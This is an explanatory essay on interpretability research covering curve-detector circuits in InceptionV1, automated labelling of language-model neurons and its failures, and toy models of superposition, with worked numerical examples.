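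InceptionV1 has ten curve detectors in layer 3b, an early layer. Each responds to curves in one orientation with a radius of around 60 pixels, and together they cover almost all orientations. Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that these neurons detect curves. *Curve Detectors* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2020) develops the arguments about the neurons' behaviour.

The argument from feature visualization is that optimising an image to activate the neurons reliably produces a curve, even with an extra term that rewards variety. If the neurons responded equally to something else, it should have appeared too.

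For the argument from dataset examples, which uses photographs, Cammarata and colleagues concentrated on one neuron, 3b:379, which fires in 11% of cases. Nick Cammarata labelled more than 800 image patches by hand, without seeing how strongly each one activated the neuron. He sorted them into curves of the right orientation, imperfect curves, images without a curve, and curves more than 45 degrees off. The labels separated well by activation. Strong activations went with clean curves, weak ones with flat or interrupted curves, and strongly negative values (before ReLU sets them to zero) with curves in the wrong orientation.

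Strong activations of neuron 3b:379 are rare. Most of its activations are weak, and Cammarata could see no curve in many of the patches that caused them. The team therefore weighted each activation by its size. If a neuron fires ninety times with a value of 1 and ten times with a value of 30, the ten strong activations are a tenth of the occasions but 77% of the total activation (300 of 390). By this measure, curves and imperfect curves account for 55% of the activation of 3b:379.

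A share of 55% is lower than one might expect from the most carefully studied neurons in the field. The researchers attribute the rest to labelling errors and to noisy images that make the neuron misfire. They support this by tracing which neurons in the layer below, 3a, contributed to each activation. Before ReLU, the value of 3b:379 is approximately a weighted sum of the activations in 3a, so multiplying each activation by its weight estimates what one neuron contributed at one position. When the team made a feature visualization of these contributions, many patches that Cammarata had labelled as lacking a curve turned out to contain faint ones. The researchers even suggest that the neuron detects curves better than people do. The visualization is weaker evidence than it looks, because it is built from neurons that themselves respond to small curves and lines, so it would tend to contain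 curves in any case. Having a second person label the same patches would have been a useful check, especially since Cammarata reported that after hundreds of curves he began to struggle to tell faint ones from afterimages.

Synthetic examples avoid the labelling problem. The researchers drew curves with every combination of orientation and curvature and measured how the neurons responded. The best drawings produced activations up to 24 standard deviations above the neurons' average on the dataset. Colour, brightness and whether the shape was filled in made little difference. Angles activated a neuron when one side of the angle lined up with the curve that neuron detects, and the response grew as the researchers rounded the corner into an arc.

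These drawings also showed that barely perceptible changes in orientation or curvature sometimes moved the neurons' responses by several standard deviations. The neurons detect curves, but less smoothly and dependably than the word "detector" suggests.

For the joint tuning argument, the team tested whether the neurons form a family by rotating a photograph that activated one detector. As the photograph rotated, that detector gradually stopped firing and the detector for the next orientation started.

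None of these arguments requires looking at the weights, so an ambitious atlas could have included all four. The remaining three come from the circuit: how earlier neurons produce the curve detectors, how later neurons use them, and whether a person who understands the mechanism can rebuild it.

### Reading a grid of weights

Layer 3a contains simpler curve detectors, and the neurons in 3b get much of their input from these. A 5 × 5 grid of weights connects each pair. (In the network itself, this grid comes from two successive steps with a ReLU between them. Multiplying the steps together, as the researchers did, leaves out that ReLU.)

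When an early and a later detector have the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid lie along the curve, with zeros or small negative numbers around them. The made-up grid below is for a neuron that detects arches (curves that open downwards).

| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 1 |
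| Row 3 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the image contains an arch in this place, and the early detector has an activation of 1 at each of the seven positions along it. The contributions add up to 1 + 2 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 8. If the same arch sits one row lower, the early detector fires at two of the old positions and five new ones, so the sum falls to 1, and the later neuron would instead fire one position further down. So the later neuron fires when small pieces of curve lie along a larger curve of the same orientation.

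The grids for early detectors of the opposite orientation have negative weights along the curve, so a curve facing the wrong way lowers the total. When the two orientations are similar but not identical, the positive weights are stronger on the side where they match better. Across the family of curve detectors, the whole pattern of weights rotates with the detector's orientation. Olah and colleagues call this an equivariant circuit. The rotation is the strongest evidence that this interpretation is correct, because ten separate sets of weights are very unlikely to rotate together by chance.

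The curve detectors feed into later neurons for circles, spirals and curved surfaces, which also combine the curves as one would expect. The researchers acknowledge that they did not understand the role of many smaller weights, so the circuit may not be the whole explanation.

*Pruning for Feature-Preserving Circuits in CNNs* (2022) later tested a related idea without reading weights by eye. It took a feature in a convolutional network that responds to circular shapes and deleted weights while preserving the feature's response to chosen images. When those images were arcs at one rotation, the remaining subcircuit still responded to arcs of different sizes at that rotation, but no longer to arcs at other rotations. The network apparently uses separate weights for the different parts of a circle and the same weights for large and small circles. This agrees with the claim in *Zoom In* that one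 can see a circle detector assembled from curves.

### Rebuilding the curve detectors by hand

*Curve Circuits* (Cammarata, Goh and colleagues, 2021) traces the mechanism back to the pixels. The first layers contain Gabor filters, which respond to stripes and edges at particular angles. Later neurons combine these into lines, then into lines and early curves, and finally into the curve detectors of layer 3b. At each stage the positive weights run along the shape that the next neuron detects.

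They then wrote a small Python program that used this account, rather than the trained values, to set the weights of hundreds of neurons across five layers of an empty network. The circuit involves about 50,000 weights, far too many to choose one by one. But the detectors in a family are rotated versions of one another, so a person who understands one can produce the others by turning it. The team estimated that this reduces the work about fiftyfold.

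When the researchers tested both versions on drawings of curves, the hand-written neurons approximated the natural ones across a range of radii and orientations. They were less tolerant of different colours and textures because the team had left out most of the circuitry that provides this tolerance.

This is a demanding test, and atlas labels have no comparable one. Someone who had misread the weights, or come up with a plausible explanation after the fact, would be unlikely to produce working curve detectors. The test shows that the described algorithm is sufficient to detect curves, but it can't rule out that the trained neurons also do something else. Agreement on clean drawings also doesn't establish how well the hand-written neurons would serve the rest of the network on photographs.

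The team expected to spend a week on the ten neurons and spent months. They argue that most neurons don't require this much work, since a feature visualization and a few photographs usually reveal the main function at a glance, as they did with the curves. That is a fair description of how they worked, but it means that their understanding of most of the network still relies on the atlas, with the weaknesses that Borowski and Geirhos later measured.

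### Dog heads facing left and right

Curves are simple, and their main circuit spans only two layers, while a circuit for dog heads spans four. Across three of these four layers, InceptionV1 has two mirrored pathways, one for heads facing left and one for heads facing right. The neurons in each pathway have negative weights to their counterparts in the other. In the last step, both pathways have positive weights to neurons that respond to dog heads facing either way.

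A simplified version shows what the negative weights do. Let l and r be the evidence for a head facing left and for one facing right:

L = ReLU(l − r)

R = ReLU(r − l)

head = L + R

The result is 1 when one of l and r is 1 and the other is 0. When both are 1, the pathways cancel and the result is 0. Olah and colleagues note that the circuit behaves somewhat like an exclusive "or", which makes sense because a dog's head can't face both ways at once.

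The researchers had expected InceptionV1 to recognise dogs from any side in the easiest way, by responding to any jumble of eyes, fur and snout, wherever the parts are. An atlas could not distinguish that method from the one InceptionV1 uses, because the entry for both would be "dog head, any direction". The weights show that InceptionV1 first detects left-facing and right-facing heads separately, then combines them. The positions of the weights within the grids support this. For example, the neurons that combine a head with a neck have positive weights for the head only on the side where it belongs.

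The team also tested the account by removing the detector for right-facing heads with necks, after which the network misclassified animals that faced right. A circuit should predict this kind of result, which is more specific than the drop in a class's accuracy that Zhou and colleagues had measured after removing single units. Olah and colleagues also mention more direct connections from eyes, snouts and fur to the later head detectors, which bypass the separate left and right pathways.

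### A car detector that disappears into dog detectors

Neuron 4c:447, the car detector from the Microscope example, has positive weights for windows at the top of its grid and for wheels at the bottom.

The weights from the car detector 4c:447 spread its signal to a number of neurons in the next layer that respond mainly to dogs, rather than to another car detector. An atlas of that layer would list these as dog neurons with an unexplained second response to cars, or as failures of the method. The circuit shows that the response to cars comes from 4c:447.

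Here the network had a neuron for cars alone and then mixed its signal with others. This rules out the explanation that mixed neurons appear only because the network can't tell cars and dogs apart until later in its processing. Olah and colleagues call this mixing superposition. They suggest that the network can save neurons this way because dogs and cars rarely appear in the same place, so later layers can still distinguish them.

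Polysemantic neurons make circuit analysis harder. If a neuron with five meanings connects to another with five meanings, the single weight between them covers 25 possible connections, which can't be told apart from the weight alone. Circuit analysis had worked so well on the curve detectors partly because each had one meaning. Olah and colleagues called polysemantic neurons a major challenge for their programme and hoped someone would find a way to "unfold" a network into purer features.

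### Whether ten neurons are the right parts

Later work applied such methods to the curve detectors. In the original measurements, the ten neurons left two large gaps and some smaller ones in the circle of orientations. Cammarata and colleagues noted that "double curve" neurons, which respond to curves in two orientations, partly fill the gaps. *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1* (2024) used a sparse autoencoder, a small extra network trained to find useful directions in a layer, and found more curve detectors in the gaps. These correspond to combinations of neurons, so a catalogue of single neurons could not have included them. The study also repeated the 2020 tests with drawn curves. Obtaining the same network was the first difficulty, because a widely used copy of InceptionV1 differed slightly in one type of layer, which changed its behaviour significantly.

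*Structuring Sparsity* (2026) goes further and treats both the neurons and the autoencoder's features as fragments. Orientation varies continuously around a circle, so any list of separate detectors has to cut that circle into pieces. The paper's method instead learns blocks of several directions that are active together. A single block stays active for curves of every orientation, and the pattern of activation inside it indicates the angle.

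If θ is the orientation, the block's contribution to the layer can be written as a sum of waves,

m(θ) = c₀ + c₁ cos θ + s₁ sin θ + c₂ cos 2θ + s₂ sin 2θ + …

where each c and s is a list of numbers with one entry per neuron. The waves with θ repeat after 360 degrees, and those with 2θ repeat after 180. This explains an observation from 2020. Some curve neurons in the layers before 3b respond to a curve and also, more weakly, to the same curve turned upside down, a second response that Cammarata and colleagues called an echo. According to *Structuring Sparsity*, curve neurons that repeat after 180 degrees draw on the 2θ part of the pattern.

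The original findings still hold, since the neurons respond to curves as the team described. The team had treated the ten detectors as a family because together they cover the full circle of orientations. Under the later result, that circle is the basic feature, and the neurons are ten readings of it.

### Evidence for universality

The universality claim had the least support in 2020, and Olah and colleagues said their evidence for it was only anecdotal. They had found curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a residual network, and had also seen some low-level features in networks trained on scenes. But all of these are convolutional networks trained on photographs, and the features come from early layers, where researchers already expected similarities. Two neurons can also fire together while detecting different things, such as fur and dogs'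 bodies.

They proposed a better test, in which researchers would identify the same features in several layers of several networks and then show that the weights between them have the same structure. How much effort circuit analysis deserves depends on whether the claim is true. If it is, findings from one network carry over to others, and one could imagine a periodic table of visual features. If it is mostly false, researchers have to start again with each new model and should choose the few that matter most to society.

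*Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) reports curve detectors in a different kind of network, transformers that process images, among some 6,600 features that people had annotated. To confirm them, the researchers made synthetic images filled with curves of varying angle and curvature and plotted each feature's highest activation at each angle, much as the 2020 study had done for neurons. Transformers lack the sliding grids of convolutional networks, so the similarity can't come from that part of the design. The highest activation shows which angles a feature can respond to, but not how consistently it responds to them. These detectors are also learned directions rather than single neurons, so the result is stronger evidence for universal features than for universal neurons.

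The harder part of the claim is about circuits, and its clearest test used very small networks. In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) trained networks to combine elements of mathematical groups, a task where they could list all the solutions the networks tended to learn. Different networks used algorithms from the same general family, but which ones they learned, and in what order, varied between training runs.

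## Labelling the neurons of language models

An atlas of an image network can show a picture for each neuron, but the neurons of a language model respond to text, so their entries have to be example sentences or written labels. Until 2023, researchers mostly read such examples themselves and published findings on the few neurons that stood out. That year, OpenAI used one language model to label every neuron of another and to score each label, which gave critics far more to test.

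### Neurons found by hand

The best-known early case is the sentiment neuron. For *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment* (2017), Alec Radford and colleagues at OpenAI trained a recurrent network to predict the next character in Amazon product reviews. Recurrent networks, which predate the transformer, read text in order and update a memory at each step. The training data had no sentiment labels, yet one unit closely tracked whether a review was positive. Donnelly and Roegiest (2019) later removed the unit from the inputs of a sentiment classifier and found that accuracy hardly changed. They also found that a hundred randomly chosen units together classified reviews better than the sentiment neuron did, so much of the rest of the network encoded sentiment too.

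Other researchers looked for facts in transformers. Each MLP neuron adds something to the residual stream when it fires, so an MLP block resembles a memory that returns a stored value when its input matches a key. In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2021), Dai and colleagues applied this idea to facts such as "the capital of Canada is Ottawa". They estimated how much each neuron contributed when a model filled in a missing word in such a sentence, and called the main contributors knowledge neurons. Suppressing these neurons weakened the model's expression of the fact, and amplifying them strengthened it. The researchers acknowledged that they had tested only fill-in-the-blank sentences and had barely explored how the neurons interact.

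In *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024), Niu and colleagues called the theory that certain neurons store facts an oversimplification at best. They found that the methods used to edit facts also change how a model handles grammar, such as the choice between "this" and "these". If a method for finding stored facts works equally well on grammar, its success is not good evidence that the neurons store facts. They accept that MLP weights hold patterns people can interpret, but not that these patterns amount to knowledge.

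### Explain, simulate and score

*Language models can explain neurons in language models* (Bills, Cammarata et al., May 2023) labelled all 307,200 MLP neurons of GPT-2 XL, a 2019 OpenAI model with 48 layers of 6,400 neurons each. GPT-4, then OpenAI's strongest model, wrote the labels. The procedure has three steps.

1. **Explain.** The researchers run many texts through GPT-2 XL and select those that activate the neuron most strongly. GPT-4 receives these texts as lists of tokens, each with its activation on a scale from 0 to 10, and writes a short description of what the neuron responds to. According to Atkinson and Feucht (2024), in *Automated Interpretability*, the team used the top 20 of 50,000 texts because strongly activating texts led to better descriptions than random ones.
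2. **Simulate.** GPT-4 then receives the description and some other texts, without the activations. For each token it predicts how strongly a neuron that fits the description would fire.
3. **Score.** A program compares the predicted activations with the real ones.

The score is the correlation between the two. If aᵢ is the neuron's activation on token i, sᵢ is the simulated activation, and ā and s̄ are their averages,

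score = Σ(aᵢ − ā)(sᵢ − s̄) / √[ Σ(aᵢ − ā)² × Σ(sᵢ − s̄)² ]

A score of 1 means that the simulated activations rise and fall exactly in proportion to the real ones, and 0 means that the two have no linear relationship. Suppose a neuron responds to days and, half as strongly, to months. The table gives its activations on one short sentence and the activations simulated from two candidate labels.

| | We | met | on | Monday | in | May | Score |
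|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real activation | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 4 | |
| Simulated from "days of the week" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0 | 0.88 |
| Simulated from "days and months" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0.93 |

For "days of the week", the averages are 2 and 1.67, the numerator is 60, and the score is 60 / √(56 × 83.3) ≈ 0.88. The score is high even though the label does not cover the response to "May", because the largest activations have the most influence on a correlation.

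A correlation also ignores what the neuron does to the model's output. Bills and colleagues therefore developed a second score based on an intervention. They replaced the neuron's activations with the simulated ones and measured how much GPT-2 XL's predictions of the next token changed. They then did the same with the neuron's average activation in place of the simulation:

ablation score = 1 − (change with simulated activations) / (change with the average activation)

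If the simulated activations changed the predictions by 0.02 and the average changed them by 0.08, the score would be 1 − 0.02/0.08 = 0.75. This score takes far more computing than the correlation, so the team mostly used the correlation, which they found to be a reasonable substitute. They also confirmed that people preferred the labels with higher scores, a sensible check because GPT-4 might have written labels that only GPT-4 could use.

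### How well GPT-4 labelled GPT-2

Most of the labels were poor. Their average score was 0.151, and in most layers the most common scores were close to 0, according to *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description* (Choi, Huang and colleagues, 2024). OpenAI reported that over 1,000 neurons had labels scoring at least 0.8. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons* (Huang, Geiger and colleagues, 2023) puts the number at about 1,700, or 0.6% of the total. OpenAI wrote that "the vast majority of our explanations score poorly" and that most of the well-explained neurons were not very interesting.

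Contractors who labelled the same kind of neurons did better than GPT-4. Scores fell from the early layers to the late ones, and fell steeply as the models being labelled got larger. OpenAI suggested that the two trends might be connected, since later layers may be harder to explain. Scores rose slowly as the models writing the labels became more capable. They also rose when GPT-4 came up with counterexamples and revised its label after seeing how the neuron responded to them.

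People found some of the more interesting neurons by using the scores to search for them. Dan Mossing, one of the researchers, compared neurons with a simple baseline that predicts activations from the current token alone. If the baseline predicts a neuron badly, that neuron must depend on the context, and the comparison led him to neurons that respond to similes.

Like the entries in earlier atlases, the labels leave out a neuron's effect on later layers. OpenAI's example is a neuron that fires on full stops. It might cause later layers to capitalise the next word, or it might help to count sentences, but the label would be "full stops" either way.

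### Labels that depend on the collection of texts

The texts that activate a neuron most strongly depend on which texts the researchers use. Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, had already shown this in BERT, a language model from Google. They ran a large set of sentences through the model, chose a neuron in the final layer and read the sentences that activated it most. These sentences seemed to share a clear theme, but when the researchers did the same with a different set of sentences, the neuron seemed to have a different theme.

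Suppose, for example, that a neuron's activation is about 9 for sentences about songs and about 6 for sentences about battles. An encyclopaedia contains hundreds of both, so the twenty sentences that activate the neuron most will all concern songs. In a collection of war novels that never mention a song, the top twenty will all concern battles. Someone who labels the neuron from either collection will find twenty consistent examples and no sign that it also responds to the other subject. More examples from the same collection won't help unless they include weaker activations.

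Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion partly to the geometry of BERT's activations and partly to common text collections, which cover only narrow slices of the possible sentences. A direction may track a concept everywhere, only among similar sentences, or only within one dataset, and a list of top examples isn't enough to tell which. Bolukbasi and colleagues recommend using several datasets. Bills and colleagues drew the texts for both labelling and scoring from GPT-2's training data, so their scores can't show whether a label would hold for other kinds of text.

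### Labels that fail when someone tests them

Huang and colleagues tested 300 of GPT-4's best labels, all with scores of at least 0.8, to see whether each neuron fires on everything its label covers and on nothing else. To check the first part, they had another language model list words and phrases that fit the label and put them into sentences. They inspected these sentences by hand and found more than 95% of them valid. To check the second part, they searched a large collection of text for passages that activate the neuron and had the language model judge whether each one fits the label.

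Only 64% of the examples that fitted a label activated the neuron, and only 50% of the examples that activated the neuron fitted the label. A neuron labelled "days of the week" fired on "Wednesday" but not on "Thursday", and it also fired in a sentence about Philadelphia. Another neuron, whose label covered the names of mathematicians, scientists and artists, fired on "Einstein" but not on "Stephen Hawking". Labels assigned at random did much worse, so GPT-4's labels contained information. Within this group of 300, though, labels that GPT-4 scored higher were no more accurate.

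The test is stricter than the correlation in one respect, because Huang and colleagues counted any activation above zero as firing. Like the curve detectors in InceptionV1, a neuron can activate weakly on many inputs that don't fit its main role, and each of these counts fully against the label. These weak activations may explain some of the passages that activated a neuron without fitting its label, but they can't explain why the neuron for days of the week did not fire on "Thursday".

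Huang and colleagues also worked out how a wrong label can get a perfect score. Bills and colleagues scored each label on only ten excerpts, five with the neuron's strongest activations and five chosen at random. A neuron that fires only on "2000", for example, might be labelled "the years 2000 and 2001". The mistake affects the score only if "2001" appears in the excerpts. If one excerpt in a thousand contains it, the chance that at least one of the five random excerpts does is 1 − 0.999⁵, or about 0.5%, so the label would almost always get a perfect score even though half of what it covers is wrong.

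Their second experiment used activation patching to test whether the labels identify neurons that the model relies on. Suppose GPT-2 XL correctly completes "The year after 2023 is", and a neuron has the label "years". If the model relies on this neuron to represent the year, replacing the neuron's activation with its activation for "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001.

The researchers ran tests of this kind for numbers, verbs, expressions of time and places, which together cover about 80,000 of the labels. The tasks included converting miles to kilometres, putting verbs into the past tense and naming capitals. They ranked neurons in three ways, patched the highest-ranked ones and counted how often the answer changed as predicted:

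- Neurons ranked by how well GPT-4's labels matched the concept had about as much effect as randomly chosen neurons on most tasks. The exception was numbers, where the labels did better than chance.
- Neurons whose activations were high for the relevant words in the test and low for other words had a much larger effect.

The second group had an advantage because the researchers chose it using the test inputs. But it shows that there were neurons that affected these tasks and that the labels did not identify them. Even so, Huang and colleagues found no task in which patching a single neuron changed the model's behaviour in the expected way. In the first layer, they needed the best 20% of neurons to produce 80% of the effect.

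Yin, Gu and Shen (2025), in *Neuron-Guided Interpretation of Code LLMs*, found a similar problem with groups of neurons in Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. They used an existing method that labels a neuron as specific to a programming language if it is active mainly on text in that language. Setting the supposed Java neurons to zero raised the share of Java problems the model could solve from 49.4% to 51.5%. Doing the same to the Python neurons lowered the share for Python from 46.3% to 42.8%, but lowered the share for JavaScript much further, from 40.9% to 26.0%. The Java gain amounts to only a few problems and could be noise, but the JavaScript drop is large enough that noise is a less likely explanation.

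Yin and colleagues then selected neurons by multiplying the activation by the gradient, which estimates how much a small change in the activation would affect the model's error. Removing these neurons sharply reduced performance in the intended language but had little effect on the others. Selecting neurons by their effect as well as their activity can therefore avoid some of these mistakes.

### Labelling every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B

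In October 2024, the research lab Transluce published labels for all 458,752 MLP neurons of the instruction-tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. Choi and colleagues kept the three steps of the 2023 method but carried them out differently. The labelling model wrote 25 candidate labels for each neuron, and the team kept the one that scored best. Showing the labelling model plain text with the activating words highlighted, instead of a number beside each token, led to better labels. The team also trained a small model to simulate activations. The project cost about $21,000, or less than five cents per neuron.

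In Llama's gated MLP blocks, a neuron's activation can be strongly negative as well as strongly positive, and the two can occur on different kinds of text. Transluce therefore labelled negative and positive activations separately. One neuron, for example, has its most negative activations on texts about the Pacific Northwest and its most positive ones on phrases such as "east coast".

To compare the automatic labels with human ones, one of the researchers spent six hours describing 100 neurons, and could see the score of each attempt and try to improve on it. The automatic labels scored 0.61 on average and the human ones 0.55. This is an improvement on 2023, when people outperformed GPT-4, but the comparison isn't quite even, since the automatic method chose the best of 25 attempts and the human made about three per neuron. The simulator was also trained on automatic labels, so their style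 may have given them an advantage. When the team used an ordinary language model as the simulator instead, the average fell to 0.38 for the automatic labels and 0.34 for the human ones.

The two projects used different models, texts and simulators, so the difference between 0.61 and the earlier average of 0.151 does not show that neurons had become four times easier to explain. Transluce also scored its labels on twenty strongly activating texts and five random ones, whereas OpenAI had used equal numbers of each. The pattern across layers differed too, with scores in Llama falling until layer 11 and then rising again.

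Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the labels leave out a lot. The labels mostly describe a neuron's strongest activations, but some neurons contributed heavily to an answer at activations well below that range. Some neurons with labels about the Bible were also active on unrelated texts. Later researchers still used the labels to identify the neurons in circuits. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (2024) showed that the same approach also works for the features that sparse autoencoders learn.

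### Giving a neuron several descriptions

One short label for a polysemantic neuron is bound to be incomplete or too vague. In *Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM*, Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues (2025) drop the assumption that each neuron has a single meaning. For each neuron, their method collects 1,000 texts from the top 1% of the neuron's activations, rather than just the highest few. A program sorts the texts into five groups by meaning, and a language model labels each group.

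OpenAI had listed neuron 3815 in layer 47 of GPT-2 XL as possibly having a single meaning, but PRISM produced separate descriptions for it, including quantities, indefinite articles and opinions.

To evaluate a description, Kopf and colleagues had a language model write ten texts that fit it. They then measured how often one of these texts activated the neuron more strongly than a random text did. A score of 0.5 is chance level.

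| Descriptions | GPT-2 XL | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's single label | 0.64 | – |
| PRISM, average of five descriptions | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| PRISM, best of five descriptions | 0.85 | 0.71 |

The figure of 0.85 is for the best of five descriptions, which would usually beat a single description even if the method were no better, so the average is more informative. In GPT-2 XL, the five descriptions were on average about as accurate as OpenAI's single label, as one would expect if the neurons respond to several things. In Llama, the average description was barely better than guessing. PRISM always produces five descriptions, however many meanings a neuron has, so the researchers use the similarity of the five to estimate how mixed the neuron is. In a small study, these estimates mostly agreed with the judgements of seven people.

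In *NeuronScope*, Liu, Miao and colleagues (2026) let the number of descriptions per neuron vary. One language model agent writes a broad account of what a neuron responds to, another splits it into separate conditions, and a third groups the conditions that mean the same thing. A final agent rewrites each description up to five times, using its score as feedback. The team applied this to the 200 most frequently active neurons in each of four layers. Neurons in Llama 3.1 8B averaged 4.5 to 5.5 descriptions, depending on the layer, compared with 2.2 to 2.5 in two smaller models, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen3 4B. In Llama, rewriting raised the average scores from a range of 0.33–0.46 to 0.39–0.52.

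These numbers don't show that a typical Llama neuron has five meanings, because frequently active neurons probably respond to more things than others do, and the descriptions can overlap. For one neuron, Transluce's method produced a label for the names of particular American towns, such as Corvallis, Auburn and Rolla, often near a mention of a university. NeuronScope replaced this with three descriptions: the word "Rolla", towns known for a notable institution or event, and the names of any towns in the world. These look more like three guesses about how broad one concept is than three separate concepts. The single label seems better here, because it picks out university towns and explains why the neuron responds to Rolla.

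### The labeller or the neuron

Much of the failure comes from the labelling process. For one Llama neuron, Transluce's candidate labels included "specific terms related to technical information or official documentation", which scored 0.01, and a list of word fragments such as "stab", "LAB" and "CAB", which scored 0.86. The neuron was easy to describe, but the labelling model usually failed to identify the pattern. Scores also depend on the simulator. The same Transluce labels scored 0.61 with one simulator and 0.38 with another, so a good label can score low because the simulator predicts poorly from it.

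Ordinary language causes further errors. More than 30% of OpenAI's labels contain the phrase "related to". Huang and colleagues ask whether "pizza and related food items" includes all Italian food or only the ingredients of pizza, and whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" covers question marks. They suggest that explanations might be better written in a formal language, such as a programming language, although people would need training to read them.

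A 2023 OpenAI experiment indicates that better labelling can't solve the whole problem. The team started with random directions in layer 10 of GPT-2 XL instead of the existing neurons. GPT-4 labelled each direction and simulated its activations, and a program then adjusted the direction so that its real activations matched the simulated ones more closely. After several rounds, the directions had an average score of 0.718, compared with 0.147 for the layer's neurons. Both cases used the same labelling model and simulator, so the difference must come from labelling directions rather than neurons.

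The comparison favours the directions, because the program had adjusted them to get high scores. A direction could score well by responding to something simple that plays no part in the model's computation. But the experiment shows that GPT-4 could describe some directions in the layer far better than it could describe the neurons.

Huang and colleagues found another sign that the neurons are part of the problem. They trained a simple classifier to detect a concept from the activations of several neurons and measured its F1 score, which accounts for both false positives and false negatives and has a maximum of 1. The classifier scored 0.73 with sixteen neurons whose labels matched the concept and 0.69 with sixteen random neurons from the same layer. Choosing neurons by their labels hardly helped because information about the concept was spread so widely through the layer.

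## Why one neuron often stands for several concepts

The usual explanation for neurons with several meanings is superposition, the hypothesis that a network has more useful features than neurons, so training stores the features as slightly overlapping directions and each neuron takes part in several of them. This is hard to check in a large network because nobody has a list of its true features. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Elhage, Hume and colleagues, most of them at the AI company Anthropic, avoided this problem by inventing the features and training very small networks to store them.

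### A network that has to compress its input

The input x is a list of n numbers, one for each feature. They stand for the activations of an imaginary larger network in which every feature has its own neuron. The toy network compresses this list into m numbers, where m is smaller than n, and then tries to restore the original:

h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

Column i of the matrix W, written Wᵢ, is the direction that represents feature i in the compressed layer. Wᵀ is the same matrix with rows and columns swapped, and it reads each feature back by measuring how far h points in that feature's direction. Training adjusts W and the constants b to minimise

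L = Σₓ Σᵢ Iᵢ (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)²

where the first sum runs over the training inputs. Iᵢ is the importance of feature i, which determines how much an error in that feature counts. In a network that has to distinguish dog breeds, for example, floppy ears would have a high importance. The other setting is the sparsity S, the probability that a feature is zero on a given input. When it isn't zero, its value is a random number between 0 and 1. The researchers chose sparse features because most real ones are rare: most positions in an image contain no dog's head, and most words do not refer to Martin Luther King.

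For comparison, they trained a version without the ReLU. However sparse the features were, it represented only the m most important ones, each in its own dimension, and ignored the rest. The version with the ReLU did the same when the features were always active, but when they were sparse, it stored more features than it had dimensions. With five features of different importance and two dimensions, it kept two features when all were always active. At 80% sparsity it kept four, in two pairs, with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions. At 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

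### Three features in two dimensions

A case small enough to work out by hand shows how this is possible. Take three features and point their directions 120 degrees apart, like the spokes of a three-spoked wheel:

W₁ = (1, 0), W₂ = (−½, √3/2), W₃ = (−½, −√3/2)

Each direction has length 1, and the dot product of any two is −½. If b is zero, the first output is ReLU(x₁ − ½x₂ − ½x₃), and the other two follow the same pattern.

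| Input x | Before the ReLU | Output x′ |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0, 0) | (1, −½, −½) | (1, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 0) | (½, ½, −1) | (½, ½, 0) |
| (0.8, 0.2, 0) | (0.7, −0.2, −0.5) | (0.7, 0, 0) |
| (1, 1, 1) | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |

When one feature is active, the network recovers it exactly, because the interference with the other two is −½ and the ReLU turns negative numbers into zero. When two features are fully active, the network recovers both at half strength. If one of the two is much weaker, the network outputs zero for it, and if all three are equally active, they cancel and every output is zero.

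Whether this is a good bargain depends on how often the features coincide. Suppose each feature is either 0 or 1, all three are equally important, and each is active with probability p, independently of the others. The squared error is 0.5 when two features are active and 3 when all three are, so the average error is

3p²(1 − p) × 0.5 + p³ × 3 = 1.5p² + 1.5p³

The alternative is to give two features a dimension each and drop the third. The network's best option is then to always output the third feature's average value, p, which gives an average error of p(1 − p).

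| How often each feature is active | Average error if all three share | Average error if one is dropped |
|---|---|---|
| 1% of inputs | 0.00015 | 0.0099 |
| 10% of inputs | 0.0165 | 0.09 |
| 50% of inputs | 0.56 | 0.25 |

The two arrangements work equally well at p = 1/3, and sharing works better below that. When features are rare, the loss from sharing shrinks roughly with p², because an error requires two active features, while the loss from dropping a feature shrinks only with p.

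Without the ReLU, the −½s would stay in the output and cause errors even when only one feature was active. Elhage and colleagues describe the linear network's loss as the sum of two terms:

L ~ Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − ‖Wᵢ‖²)² + Σ_{i≠j} Iⱼ(Wⱼ · Wᵢ)²

The first term penalizes features that the network leaves out, and the second penalizes interference. With equal importances of 1, the three spokes score 0 + 6 × ¼ = 1.5, and dropping one feature scores 1 + 0 = 1. Shortening the spokes can lower their score to 1 but no further, so a linear network gains nothing by representing the third feature.

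With a ReLU and one active feature, the interference term becomes Σ Iⱼ ReLU(Wⱼ · Wᵢ + bⱼ)², where each term is zero whenever the overlap Wⱼ · Wᵢ is negative. Setting bⱼ slightly below zero also removes interference from small positive overlaps. The pentagon requires this because its neighbouring directions are 72 degrees apart and overlap by about 0.31. Layers with many dimensions have much more room, because the number of almost perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the number of dimensions.

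### Sharp transitions and regular shapes

To see when features start to share, the researchers gave a network two features and only one dimension to store them in. The network can keep only the first feature, keep only the second, or store both in opposite directions with weights W = [1, −1], though it then can't represent both at once. They varied the second feature's importance from a tenth to ten times that of the first, and the features' frequency from always active to active on 1% of inputs. The best arrangement changed abruptly at certain boundaries. They confirmed this with formulas for each arrangement's loss, which show that the boundaries lie where two loss curves cross.

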